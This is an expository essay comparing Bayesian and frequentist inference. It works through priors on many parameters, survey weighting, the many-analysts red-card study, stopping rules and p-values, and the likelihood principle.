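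Data also often determine a combination of parameters without determining each one separately. Gelman and colleagues describe a standard model for a fluctuating quantity, with one parameter for the size of the fluctuations and another for how long they last. Taking ever more readings within the same period determines a combination of the two parameters but can't separate large, slow fluctuations from small, quick ones. The prior on one parameter therefore affects the posterior for the other, even with unlimited readings from that period.

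The textbook confidence interval for the blood-pressure study would be 9.8 ± 9.8, which treats the bias as exactly zero. That is a stronger assumption than the Bayesian's prior, which gives the bias a standard deviation of 3. A more careful frequentist does a sensitivity analysis, reporting how the interval shifts over a range of possible biases without assigning them probabilities.

### Thousands of parameters

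If each of 10,000 parameters has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the assumption about any one of them is mild, since it allows anything from about −2 to 2. But the average of the first 5,000 has a standard deviation of 1/√5,000, or about 0.014. The prior therefore gives a 97% probability that this average lies within 0.03 of zero and more than 99.9% that it lies within 0.05, which nobody who chose the prior meant to assert. It also gives a 95% probability that the square root of the sum of the squares of all 10,000 parameters is between 98.6 and 101.4.

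Ritov argues from effects like these that a prior can't honestly represent beliefs about very many parameters. Two priors can be too similar for anyone to choose between by introspection and still give almost opposite predictions. For example, one normal prior might have mean 0 and another mean 0.002, both with a standard deviation of 1. With 25 million parameters, the average of the parameters would almost certainly be below 0.001 under the first prior and above it under the second.

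Ritov grants that if any method can find the true parameter values, a Bayesian will find them too, unless the prior gives them almost no probability. With one parameter this exception is harmless, but with thousands it can include values the analyst did not intend to rule out.

### A survey with missing answers

One of Ritov's seven examples extends a problem that he and James Robins published in 1997. In a survey, each person has some probability of answering yes, and the aim is to estimate the average of these probabilities. The interviewers reach only some people, and each person's chance of selection is known. Someone who knew nothing about the answers chose these chances to save money on a different survey.

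Suppose half of a population of 10,000 people each have a 90% chance of selection and the other half each have a 10% chance. Unknown to everyone, the probability of a yes is 0.5 in the first half and 0.6 in the second, so the true average is 0.55. The interviewers get about 4,500 answers from the first half, including 2,250 yeses, and 500 from the second, including 300 yeses.

A Bayesian who believes that people's answers are unrelated to their chances of selection will ignore those chances. This Bayesian expects the people who were not reached to be like those who were, so the estimate is practically the plain average, 2,550 out of 5,000, or 0.51. Its standard error is 0.007, so the true value is more than five standard errors away. A larger survey would only make the Bayesian more certain of 0.51.

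A frequentist can divide each answer by that person's chance of selection, a method that Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. The 2,250 answers then count as 2,500 and the 300 as 3,000, for a total of 5,500 out of 10,000, or 0.55. The standard error is larger, about 0.012, but the method has no appreciable bias, however the answers are related to the chances of selection.

The belief prior failed for the same reason as the prior on 10,000 parameters. If individual probabilities vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 and have nothing to do with selection, the averages of the two halves should differ by only about 0.004. The prior made the actual difference of 0.1 practically impossible, although the analyst only knew of no connection between the probabilities and selection. A hierarchical prior, in which the mean and spread of the individual probabilities are unknown, doesn't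 help, because it still treats the two halves as samples from one population.

Bayesians can repair this by giving each half its own unknown average, which gives almost the same answer as the frequentist method. Ritov accepts that this works but denies that it expresses a belief. In Ritov's view, an honest Bayesian might allow for a weak connection between answers and selection, but not an unrestricted one.

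With two groups that objection seems too strong, because an analyst can know of no connection without believing that there is none. If the analyst thinks the two averages probably differ by less than 0.1 and gives the difference a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.05, the estimate is 0.54, which is most of the way to the truth. Ritov's argument is harder to answer when every person has a different chance of selection and some chances are tiny. The data then contain no large groups whose averages can be estimated precisely, so the analyst has to model how the answers vary with the chance of selection, and the prior for that relation keeps its influence.

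### Why the theorems of Savage and Wald do not help

Defenders of Bayesian inference often cite Savage's theorem about rational choice and another by the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald called a method *admissible* if no other method does at least as well for every parameter value and better for some. He proved that, roughly, every admissible method is Bayesian for some prior or a limit of such methods.

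Ritov doesn't dispute Wald's theorem or Savage's. But the prior in Wald's theorem depends on the method and on how one measures its errors, and the proof doesn't use anyone's opinion of the world. For the survey, some prior does reproduce the weighted estimate, but that prior has to make a person's probability of answering yes depend dramatically on their chance of being selected. Savage's theorem shows only that a rational person acts as if they had probabilities. Ritov adds that it doesn't connect the choice a person makes after seeing one set of data with the choice they would have made after seeing another.

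The prior may also have to depend on the quantity being estimated. Ritov proves that, for some irregular curves, no single prior on the curve gives estimates that converge quickly for both the area under its square and similar quantities, although a frequentist can estimate each of them well. A Bayesian can match the frequentist by using a different prior for each quantity, but these priors can't all be one person's opinion of the same curve.

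Sample size raises the same difficulty here as with Bayes factors. Analysts with more data usually fit more coefficients, and the priors that perform well in such models often depend on the number of observations. Ritov asks how someone could justify changing their uncertainty about the parameters because they received a million observations instead of the thousand they had hoped for.

Ritov argues against subjective Bayesianism, and most of the examples have good Bayesian solutions with priors that nobody believes. The argument therefore weakens the view that a prior is a belief far more than Gelman's view that a prior is a modelling assumption. It also counts against the claim that the likelihood mostly determines the answer, since two priors that look equally reasonable give different answers to the survey question.

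### A posterior that never settles

In 1986 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman published an example in which unlimited data lead a Bayesian to the wrong answer. Someone measures a quantity repeatedly, with errors that are equally likely to be too high or too low but otherwise follow an unknown distribution. The Bayesian puts a normal prior on the quantity and a Dirichlet process prior on the error distribution, with a Cauchy distribution as the initial guess. This prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true error distribution. Yet for some true distributions the posterior concentrates near one of two wrong values and keeps switching between them as the data accumulate.

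This happens because, when all the measurements are different, the Dirichlet process in effect treats the errors as Cauchy. Suppose the true value is 0 and the errors all fall close to −3 or 3. The Cauchy density for an error of size e is proportional to 1/(1 + e²). If we assume a true value of 0, a pair of measurements, one on each side, has a relative likelihood of 1/10 × 1/10, or 1/100. If we assume a true value of 3, the errors are 0 and 6, and the relative likelihood is 1 × 1/37. Each pair therefore favours the wrong value by a factor of 2.7. The value −3 does equally well, so a slight excess of measurements on one side determines which of the two the posterior favours. The plain average of the measurements converges on 0.

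Statisticians have since found conditions under which priors for whole distributions do lead to the truth, so not all such priors fail. But the example shows that a prior on a very large space can control the result even when it rules nothing out.

### Judging a prior with its likelihood

Gelman and colleagues conclude from such failures that a prior can be judged only together with the likelihood. Their main example is a published comparison from a survey of about 3,000 people, in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters than other parents, with a standard error of 3.3. The table compares three priors for the true difference, all normal or flat.

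| Prior for the difference | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 8 points | 3.3 points |
| Standard deviation of 0.5 points | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Standard deviation of 0.1 points | 0.007 points | 0.1 points |

The flat prior gives a 99.2% probability that attractive parents have more daughters. But the proportion of girls at birth is stable at about 48.5%, and the known differences between groups are around half a point or less. A sample of 3,000 people provides almost no information about differences that small, though it would be plenty for detecting a difference of 5 points or more. Whether a sample is large enough for the likelihood to dominate depends on the size of the effect. Gelman and colleagues add that people with more data ask finer questions, so the prior rarely becomes irrelevant at the frontier of applied work. They call it a common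 misconception that the choice of prior doesn't matter, which considerably qualifies Gelman's 2011 claim.

The prior with a standard deviation of half a point is *weakly informative*. It uses general knowledge to exclude absurd values without using everything known about the problem. A recommended way to judge such a prior is a prior predictive check, which examines the data the model would produce under that prior. For example, a logistic model might let the log odds for different groups vary around zero with a standard deviation of 10, which looks vague. About 65% of the groups would then have a probability below 1% or above 99%. Few real data sets look like that, so this prior makes a strong assumption about the data.

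Simulation also reveals the unintended claim about 10,000 parameters, but only if the analyst thinks to calculate the average of a subset. Giving the parameters a common unknown mean lets the overall average vary freely, but the prior still implies that the first 5,000 and the last 5,000 have nearly equal averages. Giving each half its own mean removes that constraint, but the same problem then arises for some other division. Sensitivity analysis has the same limit, because analysts can vary only the features of the prior they have noticed.

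### The constraints in classical methods

Frequentists also need a constraint to estimate 10,000 regression coefficients from 1,000 observations, because infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. The *lasso*, a popular solution that Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared errors plus a constant λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. In the simplest case, this sets small estimates to zero and moves the others towards zero by a fixed amount. The lasso estimate is the peak of the posterior under independent priors shaped like two exponential curves back to back, although statisticians disagree about whether a posterior peak counts as a Bayesian estimate.

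The lasso's constraint therefore has the same form as a prior, but its users treat it differently. They usually choose λ by testing how well the model predicts data they held back, and they can choose another value for another question or a larger sample. Ritov regards this freedom as the frequentist's main advantage over someone whose prior has to be a belief. Bayesians who, like Gelman, revise priors that predict badly have much of the same freedom.

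Neither a Bayesian nor a frequentist can verify that only a few coefficients matter. Ritov points out that thousands of coefficients, each far too small to detect, could together explain the whole outcome. A cautious frequentist therefore claims only to have approximated the best model of a given size. A scientist who takes the chosen coefficients to be the true causes is assuming something the data can't check, whichever method selected them.

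## The likelihood is an assumption too

People who use the lasso constrain their coefficients without calling the constraint a prior. Gelman made the point more broadly in 2011, advising anyone worried about subjective model-building to think harder about the assumptions in additive models, logistic regression and proportional hazards models. The advice is sound if the data model usually affects the answer more than the prior does and the choice of data model is as open to dispute as the choice of prior.

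### Five measurements

Suppose someone measures the same quantity five times and gets 9.8, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 14.9. To estimate the true value, an analyst has to assume how the errors are distributed. The usual choice is a normal distribution, whose density for an error of size e is proportional to exp(−e²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation. Multiplying the five densities adds the squared errors in the exponent, so the likelihood is highest at the value that minimizes their sum, which is the mean, 11.0.

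A *double-exponential* distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. Its density at an error e is proportional to exp(−|e|/b), where b is the average size of an error. With this distribution, the likelihood is highest at the median, 10.1, because the median minimizes the sum of the absolute errors. If the last measurement had been 24.9, the normal estimate would have risen to 13.0, but the double-exponential estimate would have stayed at 10.1.

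The table uses σ = 2 and b = 1, which are close to the values that fit the data best.

| | Normal errors | Double-exponential errors |
|---|---|---|
| Value with the highest likelihood | 11.0 | 10.1 |
| Posterior mean, flat prior | 11.00 | 10.18 |
| Posterior mean, wide prior (centre 0, standard deviation 100) | 11.00 | 10.18 |
| 95% posterior interval, flat prior | 9.25 to 12.75 | 9.46 to 11.14 |
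| Probability that the true value is above 11, flat prior | 0.50 | 0.04 |

The wide prior carries only as much information as 0.0004 of a measurement, and it lowers the estimate under the normal model by less than 0.001. Changing the data model lowers the estimate by about 0.8. A frequentist faces the same choice of model, since the normal model gives the mean as the estimate and the other gives the median.

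But the prior has little effect here because it is so wide. Suppose the analyst knows from earlier work that the true value is probably between 9 and 11, and uses a normal prior centred at 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5. This prior carries as much weight as 16 measurements, and it moves the normal estimate from 11.0 to 10.24, nearly as far as changing the model does. The example supports Gelman's advice for analysts with vague priors, but it doesn't show that the data model always matters more than the prior.

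### What common regression models assume

In *All statistical conclusions require assumptions*, Gelman remarked that he couldn't recall a textbook that mentioned the subjective belief behind logistic regression. Yet each of the models he listed in 2011 makes a strong claim about the world:

- *Logistic regression* assumes that each extra unit of a predictor changes the log odds of the outcome by the same amount. Suppose the risk of death is 20% for underweight people, 5% for people of medium weight and 20% for very heavy people. With equal numbers in evenly spaced groups, a model with weight as its single predictor finds no relationship and gives everyone a risk of 15%.
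- *Additive models* assume that causes neither reinforce nor weaken one another. Suppose water alone raises a field's yield by 1 tonne, fertiliser alone also raises it by 1 tonne, and the two together raise it by 4. An additive model fitted to equal numbers of fields of each kind credits each with 2 tonnes. In fact water adds 1 tonne without fertiliser and 3 with it, so the figure of 2 is wrong for every farmer.
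- *Proportional hazards models* assume that the death rates of two groups, among those still alive, keep the same ratio over time. An operation might double the death rate in the first month and halve it afterwards. The model still reports a single ratio, which depends on how long the researchers followed the patients.

A prior on the coefficients can't repair any of these errors, because the model has no coefficient for the missing feature. A commenter under Gelman's post added that the S-shaped curve in logistic regression is only a convenient way to keep probabilities between 0 and 1. He thought the larger assumptions were which predictors to use and in what form. To model a golfer's putts, an analyst might choose the distance to the hole, the golfer's height or the weather. These choices come before any prior, since they determine which parameters need one.

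Kass likewise thought that the difficulty begins with the gap between models and data, which he called "neither frequentist nor Bayesian".

### One dataset, 29 teams

The five measurements are invented, but Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) examined how much analysts differ on real data in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*. They gave 29 teams, with a total of 61 analysts, the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 146,028 pairings of a player and a referee. Two raters had judged the players' skin tone from photographs, on a five-point scale.

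The teams reported *odds ratios* from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. The median means that the odds of a red card are 31% higher for players at the dark end of the scale than for those at the light end. Twenty teams (69%) found a statistically significant effect in that direction, and the other nine found no significant effect.

The range exaggerates the disagreement somewhat. Twenty of the estimates lie between 1.18 and 1.48, and the highest is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 78.66. Other differences are harder to dismiss. One team reported an interval from 1.00 to 1.03 and another reported 1.70 to 1.72. These intervals are so narrow partly because both teams treated the records as independent, although the same players and referees appear many times. Neither interval accounts for the possibility that the team's model was wrong.

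The teams chose 21 different combinations of control variables. The only variable that all of them used was the number of games in which the player had met the referee. Fifteen used logistic models, six used linear models and six used Poisson models, which describe counts of events. Some of the variation probably came from the question, which could refer to the raw difference in red cards or to the difference between otherwise similar players. Adjusting for a player's position makes sense only for the second. Deciding what the parameter means is also part of choosing a data model, but a more precise question would have removed some of the disagreement.

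Silberzahn and colleagues also asked the team leaders beforehand how likely they thought the effect was. The correlation between these opinions and the estimates was 0.14, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.49. The interval is too wide to rule out a moderate influence, but the result offers little support for the idea that analysts found what they expected. Statistical expertise and other analysts' ratings of each method didn't explain the differences between estimates either.

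The study doesn't directly compare the effect of data models with the effect of priors, because nobody varied the priors while holding the rest of the analysis fixed. The closest comparison is between two teams that both used logistic regression with two control variables and allowances for repeated players or referees. Both reported an estimate of 1.31, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.57 for the Bayesian team and from 1.10 to 1.56 for the other. Yet four teams with explicitly Bayesian methods got estimates of 0.96, 1.10, 1.31 and 1.71. Whether a team was Bayesian made less difference than its other choices.

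A single question about football could be an unusually contentious case. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took a sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 and chose one claim from each. At least five analysts independently reanalysed the original data for each claim, for a total of 504 reanalyses. The results were:

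- 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.
- 34% gave an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original estimate, and 57% within 0.20.
- For 34 of the 100 claims, every reanalyst agreed with the original conclusion. For 80 of them, more than half did.

Claims from experiments held up better than claims from observational data. The reanalysts could see the published study, so some may have leaned towards its method, and others may have wanted to find something different. The true level of agreement could therefore be higher or lower than measured.

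Larger samples did not bring more agreement. Two analysts with different priors for a recovery rate usually converge as data accumulate, but if they control for different variables, each can become more certain of a different estimate.

### One more assumption

These findings are a reason to scrutinize data models more closely, but not a reason to relax scrutiny of priors. Hogg rejects the common claim that frequentists make as many assumptions as Bayesians, arguing that an investigator who uses only the likelihood "genuinely makes fewer assumptions than any Bayesian". He accepts that no inference is truly objective, since every model involves choices, but says that the likelihood is more objective than the posterior. He is right about the five measurements, where the Bayesian and the frequentist both assume normal errors but only the Bayesian also assumes something about where the true value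 might be.

Hogg's frequentist makes fewer assumptions but has more difficulty with *nuisance parameters*, which the analysis needs but which are not of interest themselves. The standard deviation σ is one of these. A Bayesian can average over its possible values, but only with a prior for it, and Hogg points out that averaging the likelihood without one amounts to using a flat prior. Sometimes a frequentist has another way. Student's t method allows for an unknown σ and gives a 95% interval of 8.3 to 13.7 for the normal model. A Bayesian gets the same interval from a flat prior on the true value and a prior proportional to 1/σ. In this case the frequentist does get the interval with fewer assumptions, but few complicated models have an exact method like this.

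In the comments under his 2019 post, Gelman replied that counting assumptions is partly a matter of perspective. A model with fewer parameters assumes that the missing ones are zero, even though it seems to assume less. The additive model of the fields has no term for the extra 2 tonnes that water and fertiliser produce together. A Bayesian might include that term and give it a normal prior centred at zero with a standard deviation of 2 tonnes. The prior is an added assumption, but it is much weaker than leaving the term out, which is equivalent to using the same prior with a standard deviation of zero.

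A frequentist could include the interaction term without a prior and, with enough fields, estimate it well. So Hogg's point holds when the data can support the full model. But 20 treatments form 190 possible pairs, and most studies can't estimate 190 extra terms separately. A frequentist then has to drop or constrain terms, while a Bayesian can keep them all and use a prior to state how large they are likely to be.

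Another commenter objected that logistic regression is the same for everybody, whereas a prior can be just about anything. The formula is the same for everybody, but the 15 teams that used logistic models for the football data got odds ratios from 0.96 to 1.48 because they put different things into it.

### Which mistakes the data can reveal

Pearl's objection, that data expose a wrong data model more readily than a wrong prior, has support among statisticians. Box (1982), in *Ecumenism in Statistics*, distinguished two kinds of inference that scientists use in turn, estimation and criticism. He thought Bayes's rule completely solves estimation. But a posterior takes the model as given, so he held that the most essential part of criticism needs a frequentist justification. In *All Models Are False*, Mayo quotes the statistician David Cox, who divided the information in the data into two parts,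 one for estimating the parameters and one for criticising the model.

For normal errors, the mean and standard deviation of the measurements estimate the parameters, and the *residuals*, the differences between the measurements and the fitted value, can be used to check the model. Here they are −1.2, −1.0, −0.9, −0.8 and 3.9. If the errors were normal, the chance that one of five measurements would lie this far from the other four, relative to their spread, would be less than one in 1,000. This chance doesn't depend on the true value or σ, so five measurements are enough to cast serious doubt on the normal model. They give almost no information about whether the wide prior should have been centred at 0 or at 50.

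But finding a fault in the model doesn't tell the analyst what to use instead. The five measurements are only about five times as probable under the double-exponential model as under the normal model. Perhaps someone misread the instrument once, and the answer is the average of the other four, about 10.0. Or the quantity may really vary and occasionally be large, as medical bills are. An analyst who wants the average cost may then be right to keep 14.9.

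Some assumptions in a data model can't be checked by looking at the residuals. The teams analysing the football data argued about whether to control for a player's club and league. The records gave these only for the time of data collection, although players change clubs during their careers. One team leader found that including them might explain why some teams got no significant result, so the organisers asked ten teams to run their models again without them. The teams disagreed about what the variables meant, and they couldn't settle that from the data, even with 146,028 pairings.

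Pearl is still right about a prior on a single parameter, because the parameter has only one value and nobody observes it directly. In *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (2020), Hennig calls this the "Achilles heel" of his own frequency interpretation of priors. He concludes that analysts have to defend such a prior in other ways and recommends sensitivity analysis.

This matters little for a recovery rate in a large trial, but it matters a good deal for the unknown bias in the blood-pressure study. Gelman's advice to look elsewhere is weakest in cases like that one.

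### Judgements left in words

Rovetta's *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) gives a different reply to the charge that Bayesians assume more. It argues that a frequentist who picks one regression model out of many has already judged it credible enough to use. Calling the model "reasonable" leaves that prior judgement "unformalized" but doesn't remove it.

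Rovetta suggests formalizing it by imagining many competent analysts with similar background knowledge and taking the model's prior credibility to be the share of them who would accept it. An analyst who adopts the model implicitly requires that share to be above some minimum. The football study gives a rough idea of such shares in practice. About half the teams chose a logistic model, and 69% controlled for the player's position. Apart from position and the number of games, no control variable appeared in more than half of the analyses. If the minimum were one half, few of the 29 analyses would have met it in every detail.

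This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that frequentist results contain no prior judgement. It doesn't refute Hogg, because the judgement Rovetta describes concerns the data model, which the Bayesian also has to choose. Rovetta says Bayesian methods keep similar assumptions about the data and add more. He also warns that a strong prior can largely settle the result in advance, particularly if it comes from experts whose opinions reflect publication bias or conflicts of interest.

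### Where prior and data model merge

Box wrote in 1980 that it is "impossible logically to distinguish between model assumptions and the prior distribution", which challenges the division between prior and data model assumed so far. Greenland's comment *The Need for Syncretism in Applied Statistics* (2010) quotes Box and adds that everybody uses priors but most people call them models. Greenland writes that even the simplest analysis of a randomized trial depends on a prior belief that the randomization was fair and that the reported patients exist.

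The five measurements illustrate Box's point. If the errors are normal, but each measurement has its own variance drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 2b², then averaging over the unknown variances gives exactly the double-exponential distribution. So one analyst can describe the assumption as a double-exponential data model, and another as a normal data model with a prior on the variances. Both get the same estimate of 10.1, and no data could distinguish the two descriptions.

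The same thing happens in *hierarchical* models, in which the parameters for individual members of a group come from a common distribution. Of the 29 teams that analysed the football data, 14 assumed that differences between players or referees follow a distribution whose spread can be estimated from the data. Frequentists call these differences *random effects* and treat their distribution as part of the data model. Bayesians treat the same distribution as a prior on each referee's strictness. Silberzahn and colleagues' table lists only three of the 14 analyses as Bayesian.

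Suppose referees show four yellow cards a match on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between referees, and one referee has averaged five, with a standard error of 0.5. A frequentist and a Bayesian both estimate that referee's long-run average as 4.5, halfway between the two averages. The frequentist calls this a prediction of a random effect, and the Bayesian calls it a posterior mean.

Hogg gives the general formula. If θ stands for all the referees' individual averages, and μ and τ for the mean and spread of their distribution, then

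P(data | μ, τ) = ∫ P(data | θ) P(θ | μ, τ) dθ

P(θ | μ, τ) on the right side of the equation is a prior for the referees. Integrating over θ makes it part of the likelihood for μ and τ on the left. Researchers can also check this kind of prior against the data, since a study with hundreds of referees supplies hundreds of values from the distribution instead of the single one that Hennig worried about.

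The Bayesian still has to choose a prior for μ and τ, and the frequentist doesn't, so the Bayesian still makes an extra assumption, now about μ and τ. Almost any reasonable prior for τ would give the same answer with the 3,147 referees in the football data, but the Bayesian's answer would depend heavily on that prior if there were only two hospitals.

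## What a p-value depends on besides the data

Requiring a prior is a real disadvantage of the Bayesian method, but Bayesians argue that classical results depend on the researcher's intentions, which are harder to inspect than a prior. To compute a p-value, a frequentist needs the probability of results at least as extreme as the one observed. That probability depends on which other results could have occurred, and so on how the researcher planned to collect the data.

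### Nine heads and three tails

A researcher suspects that a coin favours heads, tosses it, and gets 9 heads and 3 tails, with the third tail on the last toss. The null hypothesis is that the coin lands heads half the time.

If the researcher planned 12 tosses, the results at least as extreme are 9, 10, 11 and 12 heads. These make up 220 + 66 + 12 + 1 = 299 of the 4,096 equally likely sequences, so the one-sided p-value is 299/4,096, or 0.073.

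If the researcher planned to stop at the third tail, the number of tosses could vary, and the results at least as extreme as the one observed are those that take 12 tosses or more. This happens when the first 11 tosses include at most two tails, which is true of 1 + 11 + 55 = 67 of the 2,048 possible sequences. The p-value is 67/2,048, or 0.033. At a cut-off of 0.05, the same tosses are significant under this plan but not under the other.

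The likelihood is 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ for the first plan and 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ for the second. The first is four times the second at every θ, and this constant factor cancels in Bayes's rule. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(10, 4) and the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.954 under either plan.

The same cancellation occurs with any plan that depends only on the tosses so far, because the decision to continue multiplies the likelihood by the same factor at every θ. Sosa and colleagues add the condition that the stopping rule must not depend on the unknown parameter. For example, if a friend who knew how the mint had made the coin told the researcher when to stop, the timing would be evidence about the coin.

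Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, used a smaller version of this example in a 2009 essay arguing that frequentist statistics are often the more subjective kind. Someone tosses five tails and then a head. The p-value is 11% if they planned six tosses and 3% if they planned to stop at the first head. Yudkowsky's argument is that the experimenter's private state of mind has no effect on the coin, so it shouldn't affect what anyone else learns from the tosses. In 2023 another writer set out to show that the example was wrong and ended up conceding it, in a post called *Eliezer's example on Bayesian statistics is wr… oops!*

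An online textbook chapter, *Explicit beliefs vs. implicit intentions*, argues that anyone who dislikes a stated prior can redo the analysis with another one, but nobody can verify afterwards when a researcher meant to stop collecting data.

### The likelihood principle

The *likelihood principle* underlies the Bayesian position. In *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, Peña and Berger (2017) define it as the principle that people should draw the same conclusions from two results, possibly from different experiments, if the results have proportional likelihoods for the same parameter. P-values violate it, as the coin example shows.

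In 1962 the American statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the principle from two weaker ones that many frequentists accept:

- *Sufficiency*: within one experiment, two results with proportional likelihoods are equivalent evidence.
- *Conditionality*: if a random device chooses which of two experiments to run, the result means the same as if the researcher had simply run that experiment. David Cox's example was a coin toss that decides between a precise instrument and a very imprecise one. Someone who knows that they used the imprecise one shouldn't take credit for the other's precision.

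Suppose the researcher tosses a second coin to choose between the two stopping plans. In this larger experiment, 9 heads and 3 tails have proportional likelihoods under both plans, so by the sufficiency principle they are equivalent evidence whichever plan was chosen. By the conditionality principle, the result under each plan is also the same evidence as it would be if that plan had been the only option. The stopping plan therefore makes no difference to the evidence.

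Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, rejects this derivation. A frequentist who treats the two results alike within the larger experiment gives both the average of the two p-values, 0.053. But Cox's principle is meant to avoid such averages and report 0.073 or 0.033, depending on the plan used. Mayo concludes that nobody can apply both steps to the same result. Dawid (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, replies that Mayo has confused two principles. Birnbaum's version, he argues, is only a claim that the evidence is the same in both settings. It doesn't recommend one calculation over another, and the theorem follows from it.

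In *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026) used a computer proof checker to prove a version of the theorem for finite cases. They see the open question as whether "the same evidence" is the right way to express conditionality. So Dawid seems right about the logic, but a frequentist can still reject the premise. Birnbaum himself later rejected the likelihood principle because he saw no way to control the probability of error under it.

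In *Strong Likelihood Principle*, Vos (2026) objects to the principle itself, arguing that the two plans involve different families of distributions that happen to share the label θ, so equating their likelihoods is like equating fifty US dollars with fifty Canadian dollars. The argument is less persuasive for a coin, because θ is the same physical property under both plans.

### Sampling until the result looks good

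Frequentists answer that the sampling plan is a fact about the experiment, not a state of mind. A trial's protocol records the plan, which determines how often the procedure leads to wrong conclusions.

In Mayo's example, a researcher keeps taking measurements until their average is 1.96 standard errors above zero, and happens to stop at 169. If the researcher had planned to take 169 measurements, the two-sided p-value would be 0.05. But a researcher who can continue indefinitely is certain to reach such a result even if the true mean is exactly zero, and reporting 0.05 would hide that.

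Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues (2026) simulated a less extreme case in *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics*. Each trial collected up to 500 measurements of a treatment with no effect, and stopped as soon as an analysis favoured the treatment. The frequentist analysis stopped a trial when the one-sided p-value fell below 0.05, and the Bayesian analyses when the posterior probability of a benefit rose above 0.95. The table gives the share of trials that wrongly declared a benefit.

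| Number of analyses | Frequentist | Bayesian, wide prior (standard deviation 10) | Bayesian, narrow prior (standard deviation 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 17% | 17% | 2% |
| 50 | 27% | 27% | 3% |
| 500 | 40% | 40% | 4% |

Frequentists can correct for this if they know the plan. A cut-off of 0.012 at each of ten analyses keeps the overall error rate at 5%. The trial may then need up to 669 measurements to keep its original 80% chance of detecting a real effect, but it will need only 393 on average if the effect is real.

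After many well-known findings in psychology failed to replicate, some statisticians recommended Bayesian methods as part of the remedy. Ritov finds this surprising, because if the trouble is that researchers ignore the effect of flexible stopping, it is odd to fix it with a method that ignores stopping on purpose. Ritov makes the same argument about testing too many hypotheses and working without a protocol.

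The frequentist answer is convincing when people follow a protocol, but weaker when there isn't one. Two colleagues might toss the coin together, one expecting to stop after 12 tosses and the other at the third tail. If the third tail comes on the 12th toss, the right p-value depends on whose plan they would have followed had the tosses come out differently, which they may not know themselves.

### How well Bayesians can ignore stopping

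Bayesians who use Bayes factors have a good reply to Ritov. Yudkowsky simulated runs of up to 500 tosses of a fair coin, checking the results after each toss. The p-value fell below 0.05 at some point in about 30% of the runs, but only 3.2% of all runs reached a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time.

This happens because, if the null hypothesis is true, the likelihood ratio behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. It starts at 1, its expected value stays at 1, and it can't become negative. A gambler who starts with £1 and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) applies the same bound to the Bayes factor from any proper prior, against a null hypothesis that specifies one exact value. If that hypothesis is true, the Bayes factor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching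 20, however often the researcher looks at the data.

The protection depends on the threshold. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) reports simulations by the psychologist John Kruschke in which a Bayes factor threshold of 3 led to rejecting a true null hypothesis just over 20% of the time. The bound at that threshold is only one in three. The protection also depends on fixing the alternative in advance. In a simulation in *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), researchers who stopped at a ratio of 20 rejected a true null hypothesis 4.2% of the time with a fixed alternative, but 22.5% of the time if they fitted the alternative to the data.

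Frequentists have built on the same idea with *e-values*, measures of evidence that keep their error guarantee no matter when the researcher stops collecting data. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), tests based on them have less power than the best test for a sample size fixed in advance.

A Bayesian who reports posterior probabilities from a conventional prior has much less protection. In Mayo's example, a flat prior gives a 95% interval that just excludes zero, and the researcher was certain to get such an interval eventually. But a Bayesian who tests the null hypothesis as Jeffreys did, using a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, finds that the same 169 measurements favour the null by 1.9 to 1.

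Massonnaud and colleagues measured how this affects a reader. Suppose the true effects of treatments vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is about one standard error in the full trial. If the analyst's prior matches this and the trial has 500 analyses, the odds that a treatment declared beneficial is beneficial are 19 to 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95. If the analyst uses the wide prior, the odds are 2.2 to 1, so treatments reported to have at least a 0.95 probability of benefit work only about 69% of the time.

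The results of Massonnaud and colleagues show that a Bayesian may ignore the stopping plan only if the prior describes the effects well. Their conclusion that repeated analyses affect Bayesian trials no less than frequentist ones goes a little too far. With matching priors, the odds are 47 to 1 with a single analysis and fall as the number of analyses rises, but only because trials then stop as soon as they reach a posterior probability of 0.95. The posterior is still right. The wide prior is a convention and, like the very wide priors that Gelman and Yao criticise, implies implausibly large effects. With one analysis, however, the narrow prior reduces the chance of detecting a real effect from 80% to 61%.

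Some Bayesian analyses also depend on the stopping rule, because Jeffreys's prior changes with it, as it did for the 20 patients. Peña and Berger accept that such priors violate the likelihood principle, as p-values do. Bayes factors can also lose their guarantee against repeated looks at the data if the prior depends on the sample size. If Bayesians who use such priors criticize frequentist results for depending on the experimenter's intentions, the same criticism applies to their own.

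### Cut-offs, sides and families

Frequentists also make several choices unrelated to stopping, such as whether to count extreme results in both directions. Counting both is straightforward for 12 planned tosses, because 3 heads are exactly as surprising as 9. If the researcher planned to stop at the third tail, the possible results are not symmetrical, and there are at least two conventions. One doubles the one-sided p-value, and the other adds up the probabilities of all results no more probable than the one observed.

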